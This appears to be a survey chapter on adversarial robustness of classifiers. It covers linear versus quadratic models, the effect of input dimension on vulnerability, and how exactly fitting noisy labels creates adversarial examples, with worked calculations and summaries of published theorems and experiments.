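When two classes have equal covariances, a quadratic classifier can't have lower error under attack than the best linear one. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows that a linear classifier has the lowest possible error under attack when the classes have means μ and −μ and a shared covariance. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves the same for ℓ2 attacks when μ lies in the directions of smallest variance.

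The bounds of Fawzi and colleagues agree with this for classes of equal size. The means are 2‖μ‖ apart, but both classes have the same second-moment matrix, so the quadratic bound is zero for a classifier without errors. A score of the form xᵀAx is the same for x and −x, so it can't tell these classes apart. Adding a linear term to the quadratic model avoids this problem.

Unequal covariances can strongly favour the quadratic classifier. Let both classes have mean zero, with variance 1 per coordinate in one and 1.69 in the other. This is a blurred version of the two spheres. The best boundary is a sphere of radius 1.134√m, while typical inputs have lengths of about √m and 1.3√m. For m = 500, these inputs are about 3.0 and 3.7 from the boundary. The best linear classifier has an error rate of 47 per cent in any dimension.

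They can also make the most accurate quadratic classifier far more fragile than a linear one. Suppose the first coordinate has mean 2 in class + and −2 in class −, with variance 1 in both. Ten further coordinates have mean zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class + and 0.03 in class −. All coordinates are independent and the classes are equally large. The linear classifier uses only the sign of x₁. The quadratic classifier compares the full densities, so it also uses the spread of the ten small coordinates. Numerical calculation gives these approximate error rates under an ℓ2 attack:

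| Budget ε | Linear error | Quadratic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 85% |

Without an attack, the ten small coordinates make the quadratic classifier about twenty times as accurate. But a change of 0.1 is several times their standard deviation, so an attacker can make the small coordinates of a class + input far too large for that class, or shrink those of a class − input to almost nothing. The same change moves x₁ by at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

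In other cases the attack hardly changes which classifier is best. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which the boundary with the lowest error under attack lies near the one with the lowest ordinary error. The example with ten small coordinates behaves differently at ε = 0.1 because this budget is large compared with the differences the quadratic classifier relies on.

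A quadratic model can also represent the robust classifier in this example, the sign of x₁, with its squared and cross terms set to zero. Nothing in ordinary training pushes these terms to zero, because they reduce the error on unperturbed data.

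## Does higher input dimension by itself make a model more vulnerable?

Adding inputs can increase a model's vulnerability, leave it unchanged or reduce it, depending on how the size of the weights, the information in the data and the attacker's budget change as the number of inputs grows. An added coordinate can increase vulnerability because it gives an attacker one more place to make a small change. In the last example, ten extra coordinates made the accurate quadratic classifier fragile.

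### Small changes that add up

The argument that higher input dimension makes models more vulnerable goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of models. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, the output of a linear model with weights β can change by up to ε‖β‖₁. If the weights have an average absolute value of a, this maximum change is εam, where m is the input dimension. For a fixed a, it grows in proportion to m.

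Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε = 0.01. Each coordinate then lets the attacker move the output by 0.001, which adds up to 0.1 with 100 coordinates and 10 with 10,000.

This example keeps the weights at the same size while m grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights of a network layer shrink in proportion to 1/√m. Each weight would then have size 0.01 at m = 10,000, and the output would move by 1 instead of 10. If the weights shrank in proportion to 1/m, the output would move by 0.1 at both values of m, so dimension would make no difference.

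### Random and adversarial noise

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically changes by ε‖β‖₂. With weights of ±0.1 and m = 10,000, this change is 0.1, a hundredth of what an attacker can cause. The ratio ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂ is √m here, its largest possible value, because all the weights have the same magnitude.

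For ℓ2 distances, the factor √m applies to every linear classifier. An attacker who steps straight towards the decision boundary reaches it after the shortest possible distance, r. A random direction has a component of only about 1/√m towards the boundary, so a random step has to be about √m times longer. In high dimension this component is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/m, so the median distance to the boundary along a random line, counting both directions, is about 1.48√m·r. For a small colour image with 3,072 input values, that is 82 times the adversarial distance r.

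*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that this distance is of order √m·r with high probability. It extends the result to an attacker who can choose any direction within a random k-dimensional subspace, where the required step is about √(m/k)·r. If the subspace has 1 per cent of the dimensions, the step is about ten times the adversarial distance, however large m is. In one demonstration, the subspace consisted of shifted and rescaled images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a faint overlay of these words changed a network's answer.

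For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem requires a decision boundary with little curvature. *Robustness of classifiers* tested the theorem's estimate on four image networks, with 1,000 random samples each, and found it accurate even for small subspaces. This suggests that the networks' decision boundaries are fairly flat near typical images.

The curvature of a quadratic boundary can remove most of the protection against random noise on one side and strengthen it on the other. On the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, the ideal boundary is 0.15 from every input. If the boundary were flat at that distance, an input could typically take a random step of up to about 5 without crossing it. But a random step in high dimension is almost perpendicular to the input, so it moves the input away from the origin. By direct calculation, a point on the inner sphere typically crosses the quadratic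 boundary after a random step of only about 0.54, while a point on the outer sphere practically never crosses it.

### One neuron with many inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first consider a single untrained linear neuron with m inputs. Its weights are typically drawn at random with mean zero and variance 1/m. If each input has variance 1, each of the m terms in the neuron's sum has variance 1/m, so the output has variance m × 1/m = 1, regardless of the number of inputs.

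This choice also fixes the gradient, which for a linear neuron is the weight vector. Its squared length is about m × 1/m = 1, so its ℓ2 norm doesn't depend on m. If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute size is √(2/π)/√m, and the ℓ1 norm is about

m × 0.80/√m = 0.80√m.

For 784 inputs it is 22, and for 150,528 inputs (a 224 × 224 colour image) it is 310. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 therefore moves the output by 0.22 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, while a typical output has size 1 in both.

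The conclusion is the same for other norms only if the budget grows with m. For a change of fixed size ε∞ per coordinate, an ℓp budget must be ε∞m^(1/p):

| Attack | Budget | Matching norm of the gradient | Worst change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε∞ | grows like √m | grows like √m |
| ℓ2 | ε∞√m | constant | grows like √m |
| ℓ1 | ε∞m | shrinks like 1/√m | grows like √m |

In the last row, Gaussian weights add a slowly growing factor, because the largest of many weights is larger than a typical one. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the worst change wouldn't grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the growing budget for images. The average squared pixel value hardly depends on resolution, so the ℓ2 length of an image grows like √m, and a budget that grows at the same rate stays the same fraction of that length.

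Linear and quadratic models both show the √m growth. At equal output variance, a purely second-degree function of Gaussian inputs is steeper than a linear one by a factor of √2 in any dimension. This follows from the basis functions used earlier for fitted noise. The factor of m + 2 for fitted label noise arises mostly because the quadratic model has more coefficients.

### From one neuron to a network

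Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √m growth for untrained ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. The derivative of an output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over all paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise.

Standard initialisation gives the weights into a unit a variance of 2 divided by the number of its inputs. About half the units are active, which cancels the 2. In a fully connected network with m inputs and hidden layers of h₁ and h₂ units, each path therefore has an expected squared contribution of 1/(m·h₁·h₂). The contributions of the h₁·h₂ paths are uncorrelated, so the expected squared derivative is 1/m. The hidden layer widths cancel in this way for any number of layers.

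The proof assumes that the activity of the units is independent of the weights, and it doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass that layer. Architecture can also matter. Average pooling, which replaces a group of units with their mean, uses smaller weights than standard initialisation and shrinks the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with average pooling were more robust, but less so than their formula predicted. After training, the gradients of these networks were about ten times as large as before.

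### Gradients and vulnerability after training

To test whether gradients predict vulnerability in trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the type and strength of regularisation. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, and measured how often the predicted class changed. This rate depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, regardless of the regularisation method.

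A second experiment varied the dimension by enlarging the same photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. The enlargement copied pixels, so it raised m from 3,072 to 196,608 without adding information. At every size, the networks had the same number of parameters and reached the same accuracy. Without strong regularisation, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images grew linearly with √m, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

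For a linear model, the growth is avoidable when images are enlarged by copying pixels. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side turns each pixel into 64 copies. The model can divide each weight equally among the copies, which leaves every prediction and the ℓ1 norm of the weights unchanged. So an equally accurate and equally robust linear model exists at every size, and least squares finds it if we take the shortest weight vector among those that fit equally well.

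With randomly drawn weights, however, an average of 63/64 of the squared length, or 98 per cent, lies in directions in which copies of the same pixel differ. The images never vary in these directions, so fitting the data does not correct a linear model's weights there, but an attacker can still perturb an image along them.

The networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show a related difference between training and test images. On training images, the gradients shrank during training and became independent of dimension, even without regularisation, but on test images they grew and remained proportional to √m. The dependence on dimension also appeared on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, which the researchers scaled down from 256 pixels per side. Adversarial training gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and vulnerability on the original photographs than on the reduced ones,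 so extra pixels with real detail can be useful.

### When the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin object to the linear explanation because the signal can grow with dimension along with the effect of the perturbation. For example, take two Gaussian classes with m independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a mean of s in one class and −s in the other. The best linear classifier takes the sign of the sum of the coordinates. For a typical input the sum has size about sm, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change it by εm. The ratio s/ε doesn't depend on m, so in any dimension an attacker has to move every coordinate of a typical input by about s to change its classification.

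Meanwhile the random variation of the sum grows only like √m, so the classifier becomes more accurate. The error rate under an ℓ∞ attack is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds √m(s − ε). Under an ℓ2 attack of size ε, it is the probability of exceeding s√m − ε. These formulas give:

| s | Inputs m | Error without attack | Error, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | Error, ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
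| 0.2 | 100 | 2.3% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 2.3% | about 100% | 16% |

In the second row, every new input is as informative as the old ones, and higher dimension makes the classifier almost immune to either attack. In the third row, the same total information is spread over 100 times as many inputs. The classifier is as accurate as with 100 inputs, but an ℓ∞ attack makes it wrong almost every time. An ℓ2 attack of fixed size lowers its accuracy exactly as much as it did with 100 inputs.

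### Adding features to a linear regression

Ribeiro and Schön find the same mixture of help and harm in linear regression. In their simplest example, the label y is a Gaussian variable of variance 1, and each of m inputs is a noisy copy of it,

xⱼ = (y + uⱼ)/√m,

where the uⱼ are independent with variance 1. Dividing by √m keeps the average squared length of the input constant. A model that gives every input the weight 1/√m predicts the average of the m noisy copies, so its expected squared error is 1/m. Its weight vector has an ℓ2 norm of 1 but an ℓ1 norm of √m.

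The exact formula for the attacked loss of a linear model gives these risks for ε = 0.1. The last column is for the same model with inputs of fixed size, y + uⱼ, and weights of 1/m.

| Inputs m | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack, inputs of fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 1.17 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 100 | 0.012 |

Under the ℓ∞ attack on the shrinking inputs, the model with 100 inputs already does worse than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1. With 10,000 inputs, the model's risk is a hundred times as high as that baseline, because each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.014 and a change of 0.1 is about seven times that. With inputs of fixed size, the model makes the same predictions, but extra inputs make it less vulnerable to the attack.

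Ribeiro and Schön describe a mismatch between the ℓ2 norm, which sets the scale of the inputs, and the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the attack. They find this mismatch in several influential examples, including that of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and it is often hidden in the argument.

The mismatch also matters when a model learns its weights from data. If the inputs outnumber the samples, infinitely many weight vectors fit all the labels, and Ribeiro and Schön study the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. With n = 100 samples, independent inputs of variance 1, a true weight vector of length 1 and label noise of variance 1, raising the number of inputs m from 200 to 10,000 lowers the ℓ2 norm of the fitted weights from about 1.22 to 0.14. The model therefore becomes much more robust to an ℓ2 attack of fixed size.

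The ℓ1 norm falls only from about 14 to 11, because it is close to 0.8√m times the ℓ2 norm. This factor rests on a conjecture supported by simulations. A fixed ℓ∞ attack therefore becomes slightly weaker with the extra inputs. If the inputs also shrink like 1/√m, the fitted weights grow by a factor of √m to compensate, and the ℓ1 norm rises from about 200 to 1,100.

In that setting, accuracy without an attack is often better with few inputs, which is a reason to avoid large m. Ribeiro and Schön therefore simulated a case in which extra inputs keep improving accuracy. The label depends on 20 hidden variables, and the model sees m noisy mixtures of them, with 200 training samples. Once m exceeded the number of samples, the risk under an ℓ2 attack fell steadily. The risk under an ℓ∞ attack grew in proportion to m when they divided the inputs by √m, but stayed almost constant when they divided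 them by √(log m). Dividing by √(log m) keeps the largest coordinate of a typical input about the same size as m grows.

Regularisation prevents the growth only if it acts on the right norm. Under ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, the ℓ1 norm kept growing with m at every regularisation strength tested. The lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks both stopped this growth.

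### Directions that the data never use

Real data usually fill only a few of the available dimensions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) compares the ambient dimension, which is the number of input coordinates, with the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. For handwritten digits, the ambient dimension is 784, and estimates of the intrinsic dimension from three methods range from 13 to 38. For CIFAR-10, the ambient dimension is 3,072, and the estimates range from 9 to 32.

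A linear model can be vulnerable in directions that its training data never uses. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so if no training input has a component in some direction, the weights keep their initial values in that direction. These leftover weights don't affect predictions on ordinary data, and so don't affect test error. Suppose the input has 3,072 coordinates, the training data spans 30 directions, and the initial weights have variance 1/3,072. The leftover part of the weights then has a length of 0.995 and an ℓ1 norm of about 44, so an attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.01 can use it to shift the output by about 0.44. If the weights start at zero, the leftover part is zero.

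A quadratic model has more coefficients that the training data don't determine than a linear model does. Suppose the data vary in d coordinates and are zero in the other m − d. For each unused coordinate, the linear model has one such coefficient. The quadratic model also has d cross terms between that coordinate and the used ones, and all d + 1 coefficients affect its slope at ordinary inputs. For m = 784 and d = 15, the linear model has 769 of these coefficients and the quadratic model has 12,304. Starting the coefficients at zero or penalising large weights removes the problem in both models.

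Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied leftover weights in networks. Haldar and colleagues reply that these weights vanish relative to the other weights if training with a logistic loss continues until it converges. Under that loss, the weights in the used directions grow without limit. Under squared loss, the weights in those directions settle at finite values, so the leftover part remains in a linear regression.

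The theorem of Haldar and colleagues therefore relies on a different mechanism. The data form several clusters, each with its own label. The clusters differ mainly in d dimensions, but they also have small random offsets in all m dimensions, with standard deviation τ per coordinate. A network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence, also uses these offsets to classify. An attacker can then change the network's answer by perturbing the other g = m − d dimensions, with a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most of order d/(τ√g). The necessary change per coordinate tends to zero as g grows. If the total size of the offsets stays bounded, the ℓ2 length levels off instead of falling to zero.

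These directions are used to some extent, since new data from a cluster have the same offset as its training data. The offsets are weak but real evidence about the label, spread over many coordinates, as in the third row of the table for Gaussian classes.

Adding border pixels tests the effect of dimension more cleanly because they carry no information. Haldar and colleagues added a uniform grey border to handwritten digits, which raises the dimension from 784 to 1,156 when the border is three pixels wide. As the border widened, the size of the ℓ2 attack needed to fool a convolutional network fell, then stayed roughly constant. Vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks also increased, both for digits and for images of clothing.

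Such a border does not necessarily make a linear model more vulnerable. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent gives all border pixels the same weight, and together they add a constant b to the output. Each border pixel has the value 0.5, so their weights sum to 2b. An attack of size ε on these pixels can therefore change the output by at most 2ε|b|, however wide the border is.

In a third experiment, Haldar and colleagues trained networks to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed. All the networks were about 99 per cent accurate, but those with larger inputs were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

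### Image resolution in 192 networks

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of resolution in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), 15,000 of food (Food-30) and 17,411 computer-generated images whose generator the network has to identify (ResynthDB). They scaled every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so m ranges from 12,288 to 480,000.

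For each dataset and image size, they trained four network designs with no defence, with adversarial training, and with each of two methods that clean the image before classification, for a total of 192 networks. They then searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed each correct answer. Their main measure is the mean squared change per coordinate that is enough to change the answer for 90 per cent of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this measure fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB between the smallest and the largest images.

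The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation follows by multiplying the mean squared change by m and taking the square root. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Dataset | Typical change per coordinate, 64 → 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 → 0.0066 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 → 0.0075 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 → 0.0018 | 0.93 → 1.25 |

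Vulnerability rises with dimension when measured by the change per coordinate, and falls when measured by the total length of the change. The √m rule for untrained networks lies between these trends. If the ℓ2 gradient and the margins stayed constant, the total length would too, and the change per coordinate would fall by a factor of 6.25. For the most robust networks, the change per coordinate fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.7.

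Some networks without a defence did worse than the rule. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the total length on ResynthDB also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. The most robust network did not always have the same design at different sizes. Food-30 was the only dataset where the design stayed the same, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, and the fall was smallest there.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested an assumption behind one of the theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimension. The theorem assumes that each class is spread over the cube of all possible images without being too dense anywhere. The researchers enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the main directions of variation. The box had volume e^(−λm), where λ averaged 0.80 for VegSeed images of 32 pixels per side and 2.91 for images of 96. The classes therefore occupy a vanishingly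 small part of the cube, and the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero. The estimate depends on altered copies of the images, because the method needs at least as many images per class as there are input dimensions. At 96 pixels per side that is 27,648, far more than any class in the original datasets contains.

They leave open whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the architecture of the networks. One of their designs resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on pictures and text. The encoder's weights and input dimension are therefore the same at all four resolutions, and only a small classifier on top is retrained. Without a defence, the mean squared change needed on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5, so the growing input layer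 of a network can't be the only cause.

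## Why does fitting wrong class labels exactly create adversarial examples?

A classifier that reproduces a wrong training label gives the wrong answer at that training input. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and the classifier fits that label, an attacker can take a similar dog photograph that the classifier gets right and change it into the mislabelled one. The region where the classifier is wrong can be tiny, so random test inputs almost never fall into it and test accuracy stays high. But many more inputs are close enough for an attacker to move them into that region.

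Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is 0 everywhere, and 10 of 100 training samples carry the wrong label 1. A classifier that answers 1 within 0.00005 of each of those ten inputs and 0 elsewhere is wrong on 0.1 per cent of new inputs. But an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 can cause a wrong answer for any input within that distance of one of the ten. If the ten positions are random, this covers about 64 per cent of all inputs on average.

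### The theorem of Paleka and Sanyal

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, turn this argument into a theorem for two classes. Each of n independent training samples has a wrong label with probability η, regardless of the input. Let C be any bounded region of the input space, and μ(C) the share of inputs that fall in it. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together cover C. If

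n ≥ (8N/(μ(C)η)) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. Adversarial risk here means the share of inputs from which an attacker with budget ε can reach a wrong answer. The theorem holds for any norm, any type of classifier and any training method.

The proof starts with the class that makes up at least half of C. With high probability, at least μ(C)n/4 training samples come from this class's part of C. Some of the N balls may contain very little of that part, so the proof discards every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of it. Together, the discarded balls contain less than half of that part, so the remaining balls contain at least half.

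The chance that a given remaining ball contains no wrong label is at most (1 − η/(2N))^(μ(C)n/4). The condition on n makes this at most δ/(2N), so with high probability every remaining ball contains a wrong label. Two points in the same ball are at most ε apart, so an attacker can move any input of this class in the ball onto a mislabelled one. The remaining balls hold half of the class, and the class makes up half of C, so the attack works on a quarter of C.

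In the example on the line, an ε of 0.05 gives N = 20. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 10,700 samples to guarantee that a quarter of the inputs are vulnerable. Direct calculation shows that about 30 samples are enough on average, so the theorem's constants are very loose.

### Why the required sample grows with dimension

Covering an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about (1/ε)ᵐ balls when the budget limits each coordinate separately. The table keeps ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column is a direct calculation for a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled samples, and it ignores the edges of the cube.

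| Inputs m | Covering number N | Samples the theorem needs | Samples that make a quarter of inputs vulnerable on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,700 | 29 |
| 2 | 400 | 310,000 | 290 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8.1 million | 2,900 |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |

Both sample sizes grow exponentially with dimension. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and ε = 0.2, the covering number is about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is larger than any dataset could be. (Paleka and Sanyal give 10⁷⁸⁴, which is the value for ε = 0.1.)

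No proof can remove this growth without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, where the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. For any ℓ2 budget below ¼, they construct a classifier that fits 1.01ᵐ noisy samples and whose adversarial risk still tends to zero as m grows. The classifier follows the true rule except at the mislabelled points, which are so far apart in high dimension that hardly any new input is near one.

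For m = 1,000 inputs, 1.01ᵐ is only about 21,000 samples, but the construction works with many more. A ball of radius ¼ around a training point covers less than 4/4ᵐ of the sphere, so even with 3ᵐ samples the adversarial risk would tend to zero as m grows.

The theorem is more useful when some of the data is concentrated. If a fifth of inputs fall into a single ball of radius ε/2, we can take that ball as C. Then N = 1, and with the same η and δ, about 1,480 samples guarantee an adversarial risk of 5 per cent in any dimension.

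An earlier theorem by Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, relies entirely on such concentration. It assumes that a limited number of small balls hold much of the data and that each ball contains only one class. Under these assumptions, all inputs in the balls are vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that such balls would contain only one class in image data, because CIFAR-10 images of different classes are about as far apart as images of the same class.

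### What happens in trained networks

Sanyal and colleagues studied benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training labels exactly but still predicts new data well. To test whether such a model also withstands adversarial attacks, they built a small task from one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a handwritten 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples is one of these images plus Gaussian noise in every pixel. They flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer fully connected network, and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel.

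When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the examples of each class were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both the test error and the error under attack stayed low. At 0.3, the error under attack increased rapidly once the network began to fit wrong labels, while the test error remained very low. At 0.5, the network fitted all the labels, and the test error rose, but the error under attack rose more.

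Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last hidden layer, as expected from the mechanism. They were also much rarer early in training, when the network had learned the two classes but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. Stopping training early can therefore make a network more robust.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full set of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with three standard image networks. As they assigned random labels to more of the training images, the error under attack rose sharply, while the test error rose much more slowly.

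Adversarial training avoids part of this problem. After Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15 per cent of the digit labels, an ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them wrong. But if they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, since a random label is correct one time in ten. The adversarially trained network would still have fitted about seven-eighths of those. It also tends not to fit unusual images with correct labels, which lowers its accuracy on similar test images.

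The theorem cannot explain how strong the effect is in these networks. For one of them, DenseNet121, Paleka and Sanyal compare two settings that both give about 80 per cent error under attack: 10 per cent label noise with a budget of 0.004, and 70 per cent noise with a budget of 0.001. If the data had k dimensions, a budget four times smaller would need 4ᵏ times as much noise. It needed only seven times as much, which gives k ≈ 1.4, far below the 9 to 32 intrinsic dimensions that Haldar and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10.

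Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the training method matters, because a network might fit a wrong label with a region that is narrow among the training data but wide just outside it. They tested this on 50 points in three dimensions, with very little variation along the third, and flipped 10 per cent of the labels. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units fitted every label, including the flipped ones. In three repetitions, a step of up to 0.04 along the third coordinate could change the predicted class of almost any input. Balls of radius 0.04 around the mislabelled points covered a much smaller area.

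They conjecture, but have not proved, that for networks with one hidden layer, the required sample size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and hidden units.

### Random, malicious and human errors

Randomly placed wrong labels make fewer inputs vulnerable than deliberately placed ones. On the line from 0 to 1, ten random wrong labels made about 64 per cent of inputs vulnerable. An attacker who poisons the training data could make every input vulnerable by placing the ten at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

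Paleka and Sanyal prove that random noise can catch up. Suppose a poisoner who inserts ηn wrong labels into a training set of size n makes a share R of the inputs vulnerable at budget ε. Uniform noise with the same rate η then makes at least R/2 vulnerable at budget 2ε, given a training set of about

(2n/R) log(ηn/δ).

The comparison includes only the risk from wrong labels, not the risk from inputs close to the true boundary. For n = 10,000, η = 0.1, R = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, uniform noise requires about 400,000 samples. That is 40 times as many samples, and 40 times as many wrong labels, even though the sample size grows only by a logarithmic factor in theory.

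Label noise can also do much less harm than uniform noise if it mainly affects unusual inputs. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs on a line, half of which fall into a few common intervals and the other half into many rare ones. Suppose there are 10 common intervals and 100,000 rare ones, each of length ½, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and about 61,000 samples. If 10 per cent of all labels are wrong, uniformly at random, practically every input in the common intervals is vulnerable, and these inputs make up half of the data. If the same number of wrong labels falls only on rare intervals, a classifier can fit them all with an adversarial risk of about 1.2 per cent.

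Human mistakes seem to resemble the second case. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image had the label chosen by the majority of three people. About 9 per cent of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40 per cent in CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet34 networks until the networks fitted all these labels, then repeated the training with uniform label noise at the same rates, and again with the original labels.

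Uniform noise made the networks more vulnerable than human noise on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled were also more unusual than average, as measured by how much worse a model predicts an image when that image is left out of training. The comparison covers only one network design, but it suggests that experiments with randomly flipped labels overstate the harm from ordinary annotation errors.

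### When benign overfitting stays benign

Much of the theory of benign overfitting concerns data with more dimensions than samples. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) shows that maximum-margin linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still predict new data well, under weaker conditions on the inputs than earlier work required. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such results for neural networks require significantly more dimensions than samples.

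Under these conditions, wrong labels can be harmless even when the classifier is attacked. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Chen and colleagues that, with moderate perturbations, adversarially trained linear classifiers can have close to the best possible risk both with and without an attack. This is compatible with Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, which gives no guarantee when the sample is small compared with the covering number.

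Benign overfitting can also fail without an attack. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, and links the failure to too few parameters for the number of training samples.

Exact fitting fares worse under attack when the number of dimensions is fixed. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume a smooth true function and study models that fit noisy numerical labels exactly. For small budgets, exact fitting adds a term of order nεᵐ to the best achievable adversarial risk, whatever the model or network architecture. This term is roughly the chance that an attacker can reach a training sample, where the model reproduces the noise.

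More data therefore makes such a model more vulnerable under a fixed budget, because training samples lie closer together. More dimensions can help because they spread the samples out. Peng and Yang simulated a cubic function of one input with 80 samples and report these median losses, measured against the true function:

| Method | Fits every label | No attack | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | No | 0.072 | 0.158 |
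| Local polynomial with singular kernel | Yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives each training point overwhelming weight very close to it, so the fit passes through every label but is smooth elsewhere. Without an attack, this reduces accuracy only slightly. For another function, under attacks that perturb the input by up to 0.1, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 lowered the loss of the ordinary local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised that of the singular-kernel version from 1.233 to 2.246.

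They also trained a network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted the training data more closely, its ordinary test error rose by 14 per cent and its error under attack more than doubled.

### Which wrong labels can the two models fit?

Wrong labels create adversarial examples in this way only if the model can fit them. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a task on a line, where the class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. Classifiers that can use only such digits cannot fit random label errors. The one that best fits the noisy data recovers the true rule and is robust to any shift below ¼. Classifiers built from arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label and still have no test error, but with enough data, any that fits every wrong label has an adversarial risk of at least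 10 per cent.

The quadratic model can fit more wrong labels than the linear one. With a single input, a linear classifier divides the number line at one point, so it can't isolate a wrong label in the middle of a class. A quadratic classifier has two dividing points and can isolate one such label, but not ten scattered ones.

With 100 inputs and a constant, the linear model can in general fit any labels on 101 samples, and the quadratic model on 5,151. Suppose the data forms equally common clusters, each containing a single class and fitting in a ball of radius ε/2. If the labels have 10 per cent noise, a theorem by Sanyal and colleagues implies a 95 per cent probability that a classifier fitting enough samples exactly is vulnerable at every input. Two clusters require 74 samples, and 70 clusters require about 5,070. The linear model is therefore guaranteed to be able to fit the required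 number of samples for at most two clusters, and the quadratic model for up to 70.

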